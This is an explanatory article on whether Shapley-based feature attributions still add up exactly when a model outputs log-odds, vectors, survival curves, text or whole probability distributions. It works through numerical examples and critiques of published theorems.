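# Local accuracy of Shapley-based explanations when a model outputs text or anything other than a single number

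## What is local accuracy, and why does it hold when a model outputs one number?

A Shapley-based explanation divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. It starts from a base value, which is the model's output when given none of the inputs, and adds a numerical contribution for each input, such as a loan applicant's income or debts. Local accuracy means that the base value plus all the contributions exactly equals the model's output. The property comes from game theory, where it is called efficiency.

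Local accuracy is appealing because it lets readers see that a list of contributions is complete. Suppose a model puts the chance of default at 60% for one applicant, and at 10% when it has no information about the applicant. A locally accurate explanation must divide the full 50-percentage-point difference among the inputs, so a reader who sees 30 points on one input and 20 on the other knows that nothing is missing. The mathematics behind this guarantee covers models that return one definite number. Many models now return something else, such as a probability for every word in a vocabulary, a paragraph of text, or a sentence that contains a probability. Whether contributions still add up for these outputs depends on which steps of the original argument still apply.

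### From a model to a game

For some models the division is trivial. A linear model computes f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and the term βᵢxᵢ is exactly what input i adds to the prediction, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. (Even this hides a choice, they add, since it compares each input with a value of zero.) Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such terms to read off. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed to explain them through a second, simpler model that is linear by construction:

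g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is a switch, 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. Lundberg and Lee gave the name "additive feature attribution" to all methods of this form, and called their own version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Local accuracy requires that g match the original model when the switches describe the actual case. If every input is present, that means

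f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

When the model is not linear, we still need a way to calculate the φᵢ. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a suitable rule in 1953, though he devised it for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees comes to work that day. Shapley's rule calculates each employee's share using only the profit for every possible set of employees.

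To apply the rule to a model, we treat each input, such as a table column, an image patch or a word in a prompt, as a player. A coalition is a subset S of the inputs that is shown to the model while the rest are hidden, and the value function v assigns one output to each coalition. The output for the empty coalition, v(∅), is the base value, and the output for the full set N of inputs, v(N), is the prediction. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so whoever builds the explanation must define v by choosing what replaces a hidden input, for instance a fixed reference value or an average over the training data.

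### Contributions as averages over orders

Suppose a model takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs a probability. It returns v(∅) = 0.10 with neither input, v(A) = 0.30 with A alone, v(B) = 0.20 with B alone, and v(AB) = 0.60 with both.

An input's marginal contribution is the change in v when that input joins a given coalition. If A joins first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a marginal contribution of 0.20, and B then raises it from 0.30 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.30. In the reverse order, B adds only 0.10 and A adds 0.40. Each input adds more when it joins second because the two reinforce each other. Both orders distribute the full 0.50, but there is no good reason to prefer one over the other. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses the same method for attribution, describes Shapley's solution as removing this arbitrariness by treating all orders alike. A's contribution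 is therefore (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 and B's is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. Added to the starting output of 0.10, they give the model's full output, 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60.

For n inputs there are n! possible orders, and the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where P is the set of inputs that come before i in the order at hand. Put differently, φᵢ is the marginal contribution one should expect from input i if the inputs arrive in random order. Textbooks often print a second version that runs over coalitions instead of orders:

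φᵢ = the sum, over all S that do not contain i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows by counting that the two formulas agree. The inputs before i are exactly those in coalition S in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the inputs after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The fraction in the second formula is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Exact calculation needs the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions, about a million for 20 inputs, so most software samples coalitions or orders.

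In one story from Lundberg and Lee's user study, three men earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a set of questions. The first gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so together they earn $5. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so his contribution is the average, $3. The second adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing otherwise, so his contribution is $2. The third never adds anything, so his contribution is $0. The three contributions again add up to the $5 total.

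### Why the sum is exact

That the totals came out right in both examples has nothing to do with the numbers in them. Fix any order of the inputs and write S₀ = ∅ for the starting point, S₁ for the coalition after the first arrival, S₂ after the second, and so on up to Sₙ = N. The marginal contributions along this order add up to

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(N) − v(∅)

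Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends survive. Since the total is v(N) − v(∅) along every order, the average of the totals over all orders is also v(N) − v(∅). And the sum of the φᵢ is that average, because it makes no difference whether one first averages each input's marginal contributions and then adds across inputs, or the other way round. Hence

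v(∅) + φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N)

which is local accuracy, given that v(N) is the output f(x) under discussion.

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's value with no inputs and its value with all of them, whatever its values in between. Lundberg and Lee used an example in which a patient's sickness score is 5 with fever alone, 5 with a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other then lowers it by 3. Each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two add up to the score of 2, although no coalition has a value of 1. The result holds however the inputs interact or correlate, and even if the value function is a poor one. The orders in which inputs are added need not have equal weight, because any weights that sum to one give the same total.

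What the argument does need is quickly told, but both conditions matter for models that produce text.

- Each coalition has one definite value. The cancellation works because v(S₁) is the same number when the first input arrives and when the second one leaves it behind. Suppose the model in the two-input example returned 0.30 for A the first time and 0.34 the second time. The marginal contributions along the order A, B would then be 0.20 and 0.26, a total of 0.46 where 0.50 was due. Averaging with the other order halves the error and leaves a gap of 0.02 between the output and the explanation's total.
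- It must be possible to subtract one output from another, to add up the differences, and to average them. Real numbers allow all of this. Category labels do not: "cat" minus "dog" has no meaning, and neither does the average of two sentences, unless somebody first converts them into something that supports arithmetic.

When a model outputs a single number, local accuracy is easy to satisfy. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) remark that one can see efficiency as part of how the attribution problem is framed, since the task is to divide the whole difference. Many other rules satisfy it too. For example, arbitrarily assigning 0.25 each to A and B would still give the right sum.

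### The uniqueness theorem, and what it takes as given

Lundberg and Lee add two properties to local accuracy to single out the Shapley values. Missingness requires that an input absent from the case being explained receive a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if an input's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whichever other inputs are present, its contribution is no smaller in the second. Their theorem is that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its φᵢ are the Shapley values. The equal split violates consistency. If the model changed so that B had more effect but A's marginal contributions stayed the same, A's half would rise along with B's. Undoing the change would then lower A's half even though A's marginal contributions had not fallen.

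Lundberg and Lee adapted the result from a theorem that the game theorist Peyton Young proved in 1985. Young's version assumes efficiency, symmetry (interchangeable players receive the same amount), and a monotonicity condition that corresponds to consistency. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they argued that it follows from consistency.

That claim is wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a rule that adds the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution in that order. The rule has local accuracy by the cancellation above, and van Batenburg checks that it also satisfies missingness and consistency. Suppose v(∅) = 0, each of two inputs has value 1 alone, and the pair has value 3. The inputs are interchangeable, but the rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, while the Shapley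 values are 1.5 each. So at least two explanations have all three properties, and symmetry must be restored as a condition of the theorem. Van Batenburg's corrected version includes it, and restricts both symmetry and consistency to the inputs that are present.

The thesis also reports an error in the formula as Lundberg and Lee printed it, and this one affects the sum. The printed weights count all inputs, including the absent ones. With two inputs present, a third absent, an output of 2 and a base value of zero, the contributions total 1 instead of 2. Counting only the inputs that are present restores local accuracy. Both errors are easy to fix, and neither affects the cancellation proof, which doesn't rely on uniqueness.

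The theorem takes the value function as given, and no repair removes this limitation. Lundberg and Lee state the result for a given way of translating switches into model inputs, and Sarpong and Commey list a fixed value function among its assumptions. Sundararajan and Najmi survey a range of value functions in use, find that they produce very different contributions for the same prediction, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems a little harsh, since the theorem does settle how to divide the total once v is chosen. But it doesn't help in choosing v, and neither does local accuracy, because the contributions add up for every choice.

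### Probability and log-odds

One such choice is the scale of the output, which matters even when the absent inputs pose no difficulty. A model that outputs a probability p can instead report its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, and approach minus infinity as p approaches 0 and plus infinity as p approaches 1. Many classifiers compute the log-odds internally and convert them to a probability at the last step. The explanations of the two numbers can differ, even though both describe the same prediction.

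The two-input example, with its four outputs converted to log-odds, gives the following.

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No input (base value) | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| A alone | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| B alone | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Contribution of A | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| Contribution of B | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| A's share of the change | 60.0% | 60.4% |

In log-odds, A adds 1.35 if it comes first and 1.79 if it comes second, for an average of 1.57. B adds 0.81 if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second, for an average of 1.03. The two averages add up exactly to the change from −2.20 to 0.41, apart from the rounding in the table. The cancellation proof applies to any numerical value function, so it covers the log-odds of a model's output as well as the output itself.

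The scale does change what the contributions mean. On the probability scale, A adds 30 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, each contribution acts as a multiplier on the odds. A multiplies them by about 4.8 and B by about 2.8, which together take the odds from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 2. Only the total converts back into a probability, because the number of percentage points A's 1.57 adds depends on the log-odds it is added to.

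The shares barely change here, but only because of these particular numbers. If the model instead returns 0.50 with no input, 0.60 with A alone, 0.98 with B alone and 0.90 with both, A adds 0.10 when it comes first and subtracts 0.08 when it comes second, so its average contribution to the probability is +0.01. In log-odds the two steps are +0.41 and −1.69, because the same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 1, and A's average contribution is −0.64. Both explanations have perfect local accuracy, even though A slightly favours the prediction when measured in probability and clearly counts against it when measured in log-odds.

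Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found disagreements of this sort even in a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. The model is linear in log-odds, so each input's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, regardless of the other input. On the probability scale, each contribution depends on both inputs and on how widely they vary. When both inputs are at their means and the intercept is positive, the log-odds contributions are zero, but both probability contributions are positive. For example, with an intercept of 1, coefficients of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas give probability contributions of roughly +0.07 and +0.02, on top of a base value of 0.64.

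This happens because their value function averages the output over the possible values of the absent inputs. Uncertainty about the inputs pulls the average probability towards one half, so learning an input's value raises the probability even when the value is ordinary. Uncertainty does not affect the average log-odds in this way. Kumar and Chandran also show that the scale can change which input counts as most important. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) likewise has a plot summarising many predictions, in which the order of the important inputs differs between log-odds and probability.

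Which scale is better depends on what the explanation is for. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, makes a case for log-odds when a prediction rests on redundant evidence. If two cues both support an answer, removing one may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues look unimportant on the probability scale. Log-odds are therefore the better guide for someone who wants to know what evidence the model responds to. One could reply that the probability barely changed, and that someone who acts on the probability has no reason to care about the change in log-odds.

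Log-odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the subtraction in the proof fails there. The audit therefore clips the log-odds to a finite range before computing the contributions, which add up to the clipped log-odds.

On either scale, the additive model g can match the total exactly and still miss the outputs for other coalitions. In the first example, g gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 for A alone, but the model returns 0.30. The same audit measured how well additive models fit the outputs for all the coalitions it sampled on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The median R², the share of the variation that the fit captures, was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds. Both values are low for explanations whose totals are exact, but they can't be used to rank the scales because they measure fit to different targets.

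## Does the output have to be a single number?

The cancellation proof also works for outputs that are not single numbers. It needs only addition, subtraction and division by whole numbers, which can be done entry by entry on lists of numbers and point by point on curves. Each input's contribution is then also a list or a curve.

Suppose the two-input model from the previous section returns an expected loss, in thousands of dollars, alongside its probability.

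| | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No input (base value) | 0.10 | 2 |
| A alone | 0.30 | 3 |
| B alone | 0.20 | 8 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 5 |
| Contribution of A | +0.30 | −1 |
| Contribution of B | +0.20 | +4 |

If A comes first, it adds (0.20, 1), and if it comes second, it adds (0.40, −3). Its contribution is the average, (0.30, −1). B adds (0.10, 6) if it comes first and (0.30, 2) if it comes second, for an average of (0.20, 4). Adding both contributions to the starting value (0.10, 2) gives exactly (0.60, 5). A's contribution includes both an average increase of 0.30 in the probability and an average decrease of 1 in the expected loss.

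### What the outputs must allow

*Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) separates the calculation into two steps that have different requirements for the outputs. The first step finds the synergy of each coalition, which is the part of its value that smaller coalitions do not account for. Measured from the base value, A alone has a synergy of (0.20, 1) and B alone has (0.10, 6). Together they change the output by (0.50, 3), so the pair has a synergy of (0.20, −4). This step needs only addition and subtraction, so it works in any abelian group, a set whose elements one can add in any order and subtract.

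The second step splits each synergy equally among the members of its coalition:

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions U that contain i, of w(U)/|U|

where w(U) is the synergy of U. Half of the pair's synergy is (0.10, −2). Adding that to each input's own synergy gives (0.30, −1) for A and (0.20, 4) for B, as before.

Splitting a synergy requires division by whole numbers, which does not always work for outputs that can be added and subtracted. If outputs must be whole numbers and a pair of inputs has a synergy of 1, neither input can receive half. Allowing fractions solves that problem. Compass directions can also be added and subtracted (350° plus 20° is 10°), but half of 180° could be 90° or 270°, since doubling either gives 180°. Both choices would make the contributions add up, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which to use. Forré and Jansma therefore state the simple version of their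 theorem for vector spaces over the rational numbers, where division by a nonzero whole number always has exactly one answer.

Only the averaging needs division. Van Batenburg's counterexample adds inputs in one fixed order and involves no averaging, so its contributions add up in any abelian group.

### Can an explanation mix the outputs?

In the loan example, we calculated the two columns separately, which is how people usually apply SHAP to models with several outputs. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, asked whether this is just a convention. When outputs are closely related, as biological age and metabolic risk are, one might want a method that considers both when dividing either one among the features.

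Their answer is a "rigidity theorem". It starts from the four classical Shapley axioms, which it applies to whole vectors. Efficiency and symmetry mean the same as for single numbers, and the other two are:

- Dummy: an input that never changes the output receives the zero vector.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

Under these axioms, the contributions to each output are its ordinary Shapley values, which depend on that output alone. Any method that mixes outputs therefore violates at least one axiom.

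That axiom need not be efficiency. Suppose a rule starts from the Shapley values for the probability, adds 0.01 for every thousand dollars by which an input's contribution to the expected loss exceeds the average, and subtracts 0.01 for every thousand below. A and B contribute −1 and 4 thousand dollars to the loss, with an average of 1.5, so their contributions to the probability become 0.275 and 0.225. These still add up to 0.50, and the rule also satisfies symmetry and additivity. But if there is a third input, C, which affects neither output, the average contribution to the loss is 1 and C receives −0.01 of the probability. This violates the dummy axiom, even though the rule still satisfies local accuracy.

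The proof uses games whose output is (1, 0) when every member of a fixed group T of inputs is present and (0, 0) otherwise. Inputs outside T never change the output, so by the dummy axiom they receive (0, 0). The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all receive the same vector. By efficiency these vectors add up to (1, 0), so each member receives (1/|T|, 0). The second entry is zero, so no credit from the first output is assigned to the second.

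Every value function, measured from its base value, is a sum of such games, one for each group, with the group's synergy as the payoff. Additivity then extends the result to all value functions. *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) uses the "glove game" as an example. Player 1 has a left-hand glove, players 2 and 3 each have a right-hand glove, and a pair sells for 1. This is the sum of three games, with payoffs of 1 for players 1 and 2, 1 for players 1 and 3, and −1 for all three, since the three together can still sell only one pair. Player 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the others get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. If the sale price is the first of two outputs and the second never changes, the contributions are (2/3, 0), (1/6, 0) and (1/6, 0).

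The theorem is not very surprising, since its proof is essentially the standard uniqueness proof with vectors in place of numbers. But it does derive that each output is independent of the others, which Forré and Jansma assume through their linearity axiom.

The theorem restricts how an explanation divides the outputs, but it doesn't limit how closely the model couples them. Biccari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex together from blood tests and other clinical measurements of 15,931 people, and trained separate networks for comparison. For each output, the inputs had similar importance in the joint and separate networks, with cosine similarities between 0.97 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical proportions). This suggests that the networks used the inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't test the theorem, which would hold even if they had used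 them completely differently.

The theorem also allows linear combinations of outputs. An input's contribution to the difference between two outputs is its contribution to the first minus its contribution to the second, so someone who wants to know why a model scored one diagnosis above another can subtract one explanation from the other. One can also give up an axiom. Biccari and colleagues mention replacing efficiency for the whole vector with efficiency for a weighted total, relaxing additivity, or introducing preferences among the outputs. For instance, a method could assign each input a single percentage and give it that share of every output. The totals would be exact, but an input that affects only the expected loss would also get credit for the probability.

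### When the output is a curve

Survival models, which are common in medicine, predict a curve: the probability Ŝ(t) that a patient survives beyond time t, for every t. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, explain such a model by giving each input a contribution φᵢ(t) that is also a curve. The base value is the average predicted survival curve, and local accuracy has to hold at every time point:

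Ŝ(t) = φ₀(t) + φ₁(t) + … + φₙ(t) for all t

The value of a coalition is the average predicted curve given the inputs in it. Curves can be averaged like numbers, so the same proof applies.

A contribution that varies over time can reveal effects that a single number would hide. Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with an input that improves survival at first and worsens it later, then fitted two models to the data. A random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, can represent this reversal, but a Cox model can't because it assumes that each input multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times. For 95% of patients, the input's contribution in the forest was positive for at least 5% of the period and negative for at least 5%, while the Cox model gave this pattern for none. However, the forest also gave this pattern in 48% of patients for an input that was practically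 pure noise, so the pattern doesn't reliably indicate a real reversal.

To check local accuracy, the researchers calculated the gap at each time point, squared it, averaged it over patients, and divided by the average squared prediction. The square root of the result is

σ(t) = √( E[(Ŝ(t) − total of the explanation)²] / E[Ŝ(t)²] )

A value of zero means the sum is exact. Their printed formula omits the base value from the total, which would give a large gap even for a perfect explanation. Since they report values around 10⁻⁷, their calculation must have included it.

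The gap grew towards the end of the period. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of predicting survival when few patients remain under observation. This seems doubtful, because local accuracy compares the explanation with the model's prediction, not with what happened to the patients. A more likely cause is that the denominator shrinks as predicted survival falls, so the same rounding error looks larger.

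In a second experiment they compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, an older method that uses a Cox model to approximate the original model around one patient. The gap for SurvSHAP(t) was again close to zero. SurvLIME's was much larger, as expected, since it can only produce curves of the Cox form. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues later extended SurvSHAP(t) to contributions from pairs of inputs in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026). They measured the gap in ten simulated scenarios, and it stayed below 0.001 when they explained the true survival function and below 0.015 for fitted models.

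The choice of scale matters for curves too. A Cox model without interactions is additive in the log hazard, where the hazard is the rate at which patients die at time t among those still alive. If the inputs are independent, each contribution on that scale is constant over time and unaffected by the other inputs. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues prove that the same model has interactions when its output is expressed as a survival probability. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) point out in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* that the contributions generally also start to vary over time. A reader who sees an input's contribution to survival probability rise and fall therefore can't conclude that its effect on the hazard changes.

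### Linking the time points

SurvSHAP(t) treats each time point separately, as the rigidity theorem requires. That can be a drawback if a doctor wants to know what drove a patient's condition over a whole phase of an illness. In *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to link the time points. A Hilbert space is a vector space whose vectors can be lists of numbers or curves. Its vectors also have lengths and angles, but local accuracy needs only the vector space.

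Their framework first splits the predicted curve into effects of single inputs and of groups of inputs, each of which is a curve. It then applies a kernel K(t, s), which sets how much the output at time s counts in the explanation at time t:

new v(S)(t) = ∫ K(t, s) v(S)(s) ds

With the identity kernel, which counts only the output at time t itself, the result is SurvSHAP(t). Other kernels blend in neighbouring times.

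Langbein and colleagues prove that the decomposition remains additive for any fixed kernel. But the contributions now add up to the blended curve. Suppose a prediction for three hours exceeds the base value by (0, 6, 0), and the kernel gives a weight of one half to each hour and one quarter to each neighbouring hour. The contributions then add up to (1.5, 3, 1.5), so at the second hour they account for only 3 of the 6 units. As the rigidity theorem requires, the explanation loses efficiency with respect to the original curve because it mixes outputs, though all four axioms hold with respect to the blended curve.

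Whether the price is worth paying depends on the question. In a simulated intensive-care example, one input represents a shock at hour 10. The identity kernel confines its contribution to a sharp peak, while a smoothing kernel spreads it over a wider window, which may better reflect how long the shock matters to the patient. In a simulated market, however, a smoothing kernel gave credit to a price pulse before the pulse had occurred. For such cases the researchers recommend a kernel that looks only backwards in time. (It violates their own requirement that kernels be symmetric, but additivity doesn't depend on symmetry.)

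If someone wants a single number for the whole curve, the explanation can depend on whether they summarise the curve before or after averaging over the hidden inputs. The order matters for the maximum but not for the average over time. Suppose a hidden input has two equally likely values, and the model predicts (10, 0) over two hours for one and (0, 10) for the other. The average curve is (5, 5), with a peak of 5, but the average of the two peaks is 10. Once the input is known, the predicted peak is 10 for either value. The input's contribution is therefore 5 if the curves are averaged first and 0 if the peaks are taken first, and both explanations have perfect local accuracy.

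### Why text fails

Sentences, like category labels, can't be subtracted or averaged directly. Joining texts end to end resembles addition, but the order matters, and you usually can't turn one sentence into another by joining more text to it. For example, no added text turns "The applicant will probably repay" into "The risk is too high".

Recording each change as an edit, a list of words to delete and insert, can explain how an answer develops along one chosen order of inputs, but it can't produce Shapley values. Within one order, the cancellation argument still holds, because applying the edits in turn transforms the answer given with no inputs into the final answer. But Shapley values average each input's contribution over different orders. In another order, the edit for the same input applies to a different starting text, and two edits to different texts have no average.

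Single-word outputs are no easier to handle. If a model can answer only "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", the answers have an order, but we can't subtract one from another until we decide how far apart they are. For example, a model might answer "unlikely" with no input, "possible" with A, "likely" with B, and "possible" with both. If we code the three words as 10, 30 and 80, A's contribution is −15 and B's is +35, which takes the total from 10 to 30. If we code "possible" as 60 instead, A's contribution is +15, B's is still +35, and the total goes from 10 to 60. The contributions add up exactly in both cases, but whether A counts for or against the event depends on the number we chose for "possible".

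### Turning text into something that adds up

The simplest remedy is to map each text to a number. The score might be the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, or the similarity between the generated answer and a reference text. Once every coalition has a score, the contributions add up to the score of the full output. They don't explain any aspect of the text that the score ignores. For example, if two answers contradict each other but have the same score, an input that switches the model from one to the other has a marginal contribution of zero.

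Mapping the text to a vector can preserve more of it. For a small set of possible answers, we can give each answer its own coordinate, with 1 for the answer the model gives and 0 for the others. In the order "unlikely", "possible", "likely", the outputs in the example become (1, 0, 0) with no input, (0, 1, 0) with A, (0, 0, 1) with B and (0, 1, 0) with both. A's contribution is (−½, 1, −½) and B's is (−½, 0, ½). Adding them to the base value gives (0, 1, 0), the vector for "possible". A moves the answer from both "unlikely" and "likely" towards "possible", while B moves it from "unlikely" towards "likely". We no longer have to decide how far apart the words are, but the vectors treat "unlikely" and "likely" as no further apart than "unlikely" and "possible".

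This doesn't scale to free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that are 100 tokens long. The usual substitute is an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Contributions to an embedding add up exactly, but an individual contribution doesn't necessarily correspond to any text.

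The remaining option is to explain the model's probabilities for all possible texts instead of the one text it produced. A language model already computes such probabilities, one token at a time. In the three-word example, the zeros and ones would become probabilities such as (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which we can subtract and average as vectors. The contributions would again add up exactly, but they would not be probability distributions, because their entries sum to zero and some are usually negative. Log-ratio geometry avoids negative probabilities by combining distributions through multiplication instead of ordinary addition.

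## Can a whole probability distribution be divided among the inputs?

Two methods from 2024 divide a whole probability distribution among the inputs. Shapley compositions express each input's contribution as factors that multiply the probabilities. Distributional values express that contribution as the chances that the input switches the model from one answer to another.

### Multiplying instead of adding

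Suppose a weather model gives probabilities for sun, cloud and rain. It takes two inputs, yesterday's weather (A) and a satellite image (B).

| Inputs shown | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base value) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.526 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| A and B | 0.526 | 0.158 | 0.316 |

Once the model has the image, yesterday's weather makes no difference.

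Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, divide such outputs using a geometry that John Aitchison developed for data where only the proportions matter. It replaces two ordinary operations:

- Perturbation replaces addition. It multiplies two distributions entry by entry and rescales the result so that it sums to 1.
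- Powering replaces multiplication by a number. It raises every entry to that power and rescales.

Subtraction becomes division entry by entry. The uniform distribution acts as zero, because multiplying every entry by the same factor changes nothing after rescaling.

If A comes first, it multiplies the three probabilities by (4, 1, 1), which gives (2.0, 0.3, 0.2), or (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) after rescaling. If A comes second, its factors are (1, 1, 1). We average the two sets of factors by multiplying them and taking the square root, so A's contribution is (2, 1, 1). B's factors are (2, 1, 3) if it comes first and (½, 1, 3) if it comes second, so its contribution is (1, 1, 3).

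Perturbing the base value (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by A's contribution gives (0.667, 0.2, 0.133). Perturbing that result by B's contribution gives (0.526, 0.158, 0.316), the model's output. Every intermediate result is a probability distribution, and so is each contribution once it is rescaled to sum to 1. For example, A's contribution of (2, 1, 1) is equivalent to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

Noé and colleagues prove that this works in general. With ⊕ for perturbation, their efficiency theorem is

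f(x) = base value ⊕ φ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ φₙ

The proof uses the same cancellation argument, except that factors cancel instead of differences. The base value is now a rescaled geometric mean of predictions rather than their ordinary average. For two equally likely predictions of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the first entry is 0.59 in the ordinary average and 0.78 in the rescaled geometric mean. An explanation of the same prediction can therefore start from a different base value than SHAP does.

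The theorem also claims that no other contributions satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus scaling). This claim also requires the dummy axiom, which gives no credit to inputs that never change anything. Splitting the total change equally, with (√2, 1, √3) for each input, satisfies the three conditions but gives such inputs credit. The proof wrongly derives the dummy axiom from linearity and efficiency. Adding it as a condition easily fixes the theorem, and the error doesn't affect the sum of the contributions.

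### Back to one coordinate at a time

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The centred log-ratio transform replaces each probability with its logarithm minus the average of the logarithms. (Noé and colleagues use a related transform with one coordinate fewer.) In these coordinates, perturbation is ordinary addition and powering is ordinary multiplication, so an input's Shapley composition is a list of ordinary Shapley values, one for each coordinate. One would expect this from the rigidity theorem of Biccari and colleagues.

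The same holds for the log-ratio of any two classes. The log-ratio of sun to cloud starts at 0.51, A adds 0.69 and B adds nothing, for a total of 1.20. The log-ratio of sun to rain starts at 0.92, A adds 0.69 and B subtracts 1.10, for a total of 0.51. Both totals match the model's output.

So the advantage over separate explanations comes from the choice of coordinates. If we explain the log-odds of each class against all the others, the contributions still add up to the right total, but the probabilities at intermediate steps may not sum to 100%. In the weather example, adding only B's contributions to the base value gives probabilities of 36%, 25% and 44%, which sum to 105%. The Shapley composition gives 36%, 21% and 43%. Noé and colleagues also object that separate explanations require a separate run for each class. This is less convincing, because one call to the model returns the probabilities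 of all classes.

They suggest measuring an input's overall strength by the length of its contribution in log-ratio coordinates. For one iris flower, the lengths were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, and 0.36 and 0.28 for the two sepal measurements. These lengths are useful for ranking inputs, but they don't sum to the length of the total change. In the weather example, A's contribution has length 0.57 and B's has length 0.90, while the total change has length 0.79, because the two contributions point in partly opposite directions.

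The factors look like evidence in Bayes' rule, which also multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a likelihood and rescales. B's (1, 1, 3) resembles an observation three times as likely under rain as under sun or cloud. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) develop this interpretation for any number of hypotheses in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*. They also require calibration, which a Shapley composition can lack even when it adds up exactly. A reported factor of 3 is calibrated if it turns up three times as often under one hypothesis as under the other.

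Noé and colleagues estimate the contributions by sampling, so the estimates don't quite sum to the correct total. They then spread the discrepancy over the inputs, giving more of it to those with noisier estimates. This correction leaves at most a millionth of the discrepancy, so the corrected sum is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Zeros and rare tokens

Before producing probabilities, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that subtracting the average logit from each one gives exactly the centred log-ratio transform of the predicted distribution. One can therefore obtain a Shapley composition for the next token by computing Shapley values for the centred logits.

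As with log-odds, this fails if any probability is zero. The formula that converts logits to probabilities never returns exactly zero, but rounding can produce a zero, and so can a filter that forbids certain tokens. According to *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026), a small positive number can replace a zero that comes from rounding, but not one that marks an impossible outcome.

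Even for zeros caused by rounding, there is no agreed replacement value, according to *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026). Smaller replacements produce larger log-ratios, as *Modelling structural zeros in compositional data via a zero-censored multivariate normal model* (2022) points out. If an input raises a token's probability from zero to 0.1, the increase counts as a factor of a thousand with a replacement of 10⁻⁴ and a factor of a billion with 10⁻¹⁰, though the contributions add up exactly in both cases.

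Very rare tokens cause a similar problem. Log-ratio geometry gives every token the same weight, so raising one token's probability from a billionth to a millionth counts about as much as raising another's from 0.0001 to 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the length of a contribution may mostly reflect tokens that the model will almost never produce. Restricting the comparison to a shortlist of plausible tokens helps, and it leaves the log-ratios between those tokens unchanged.

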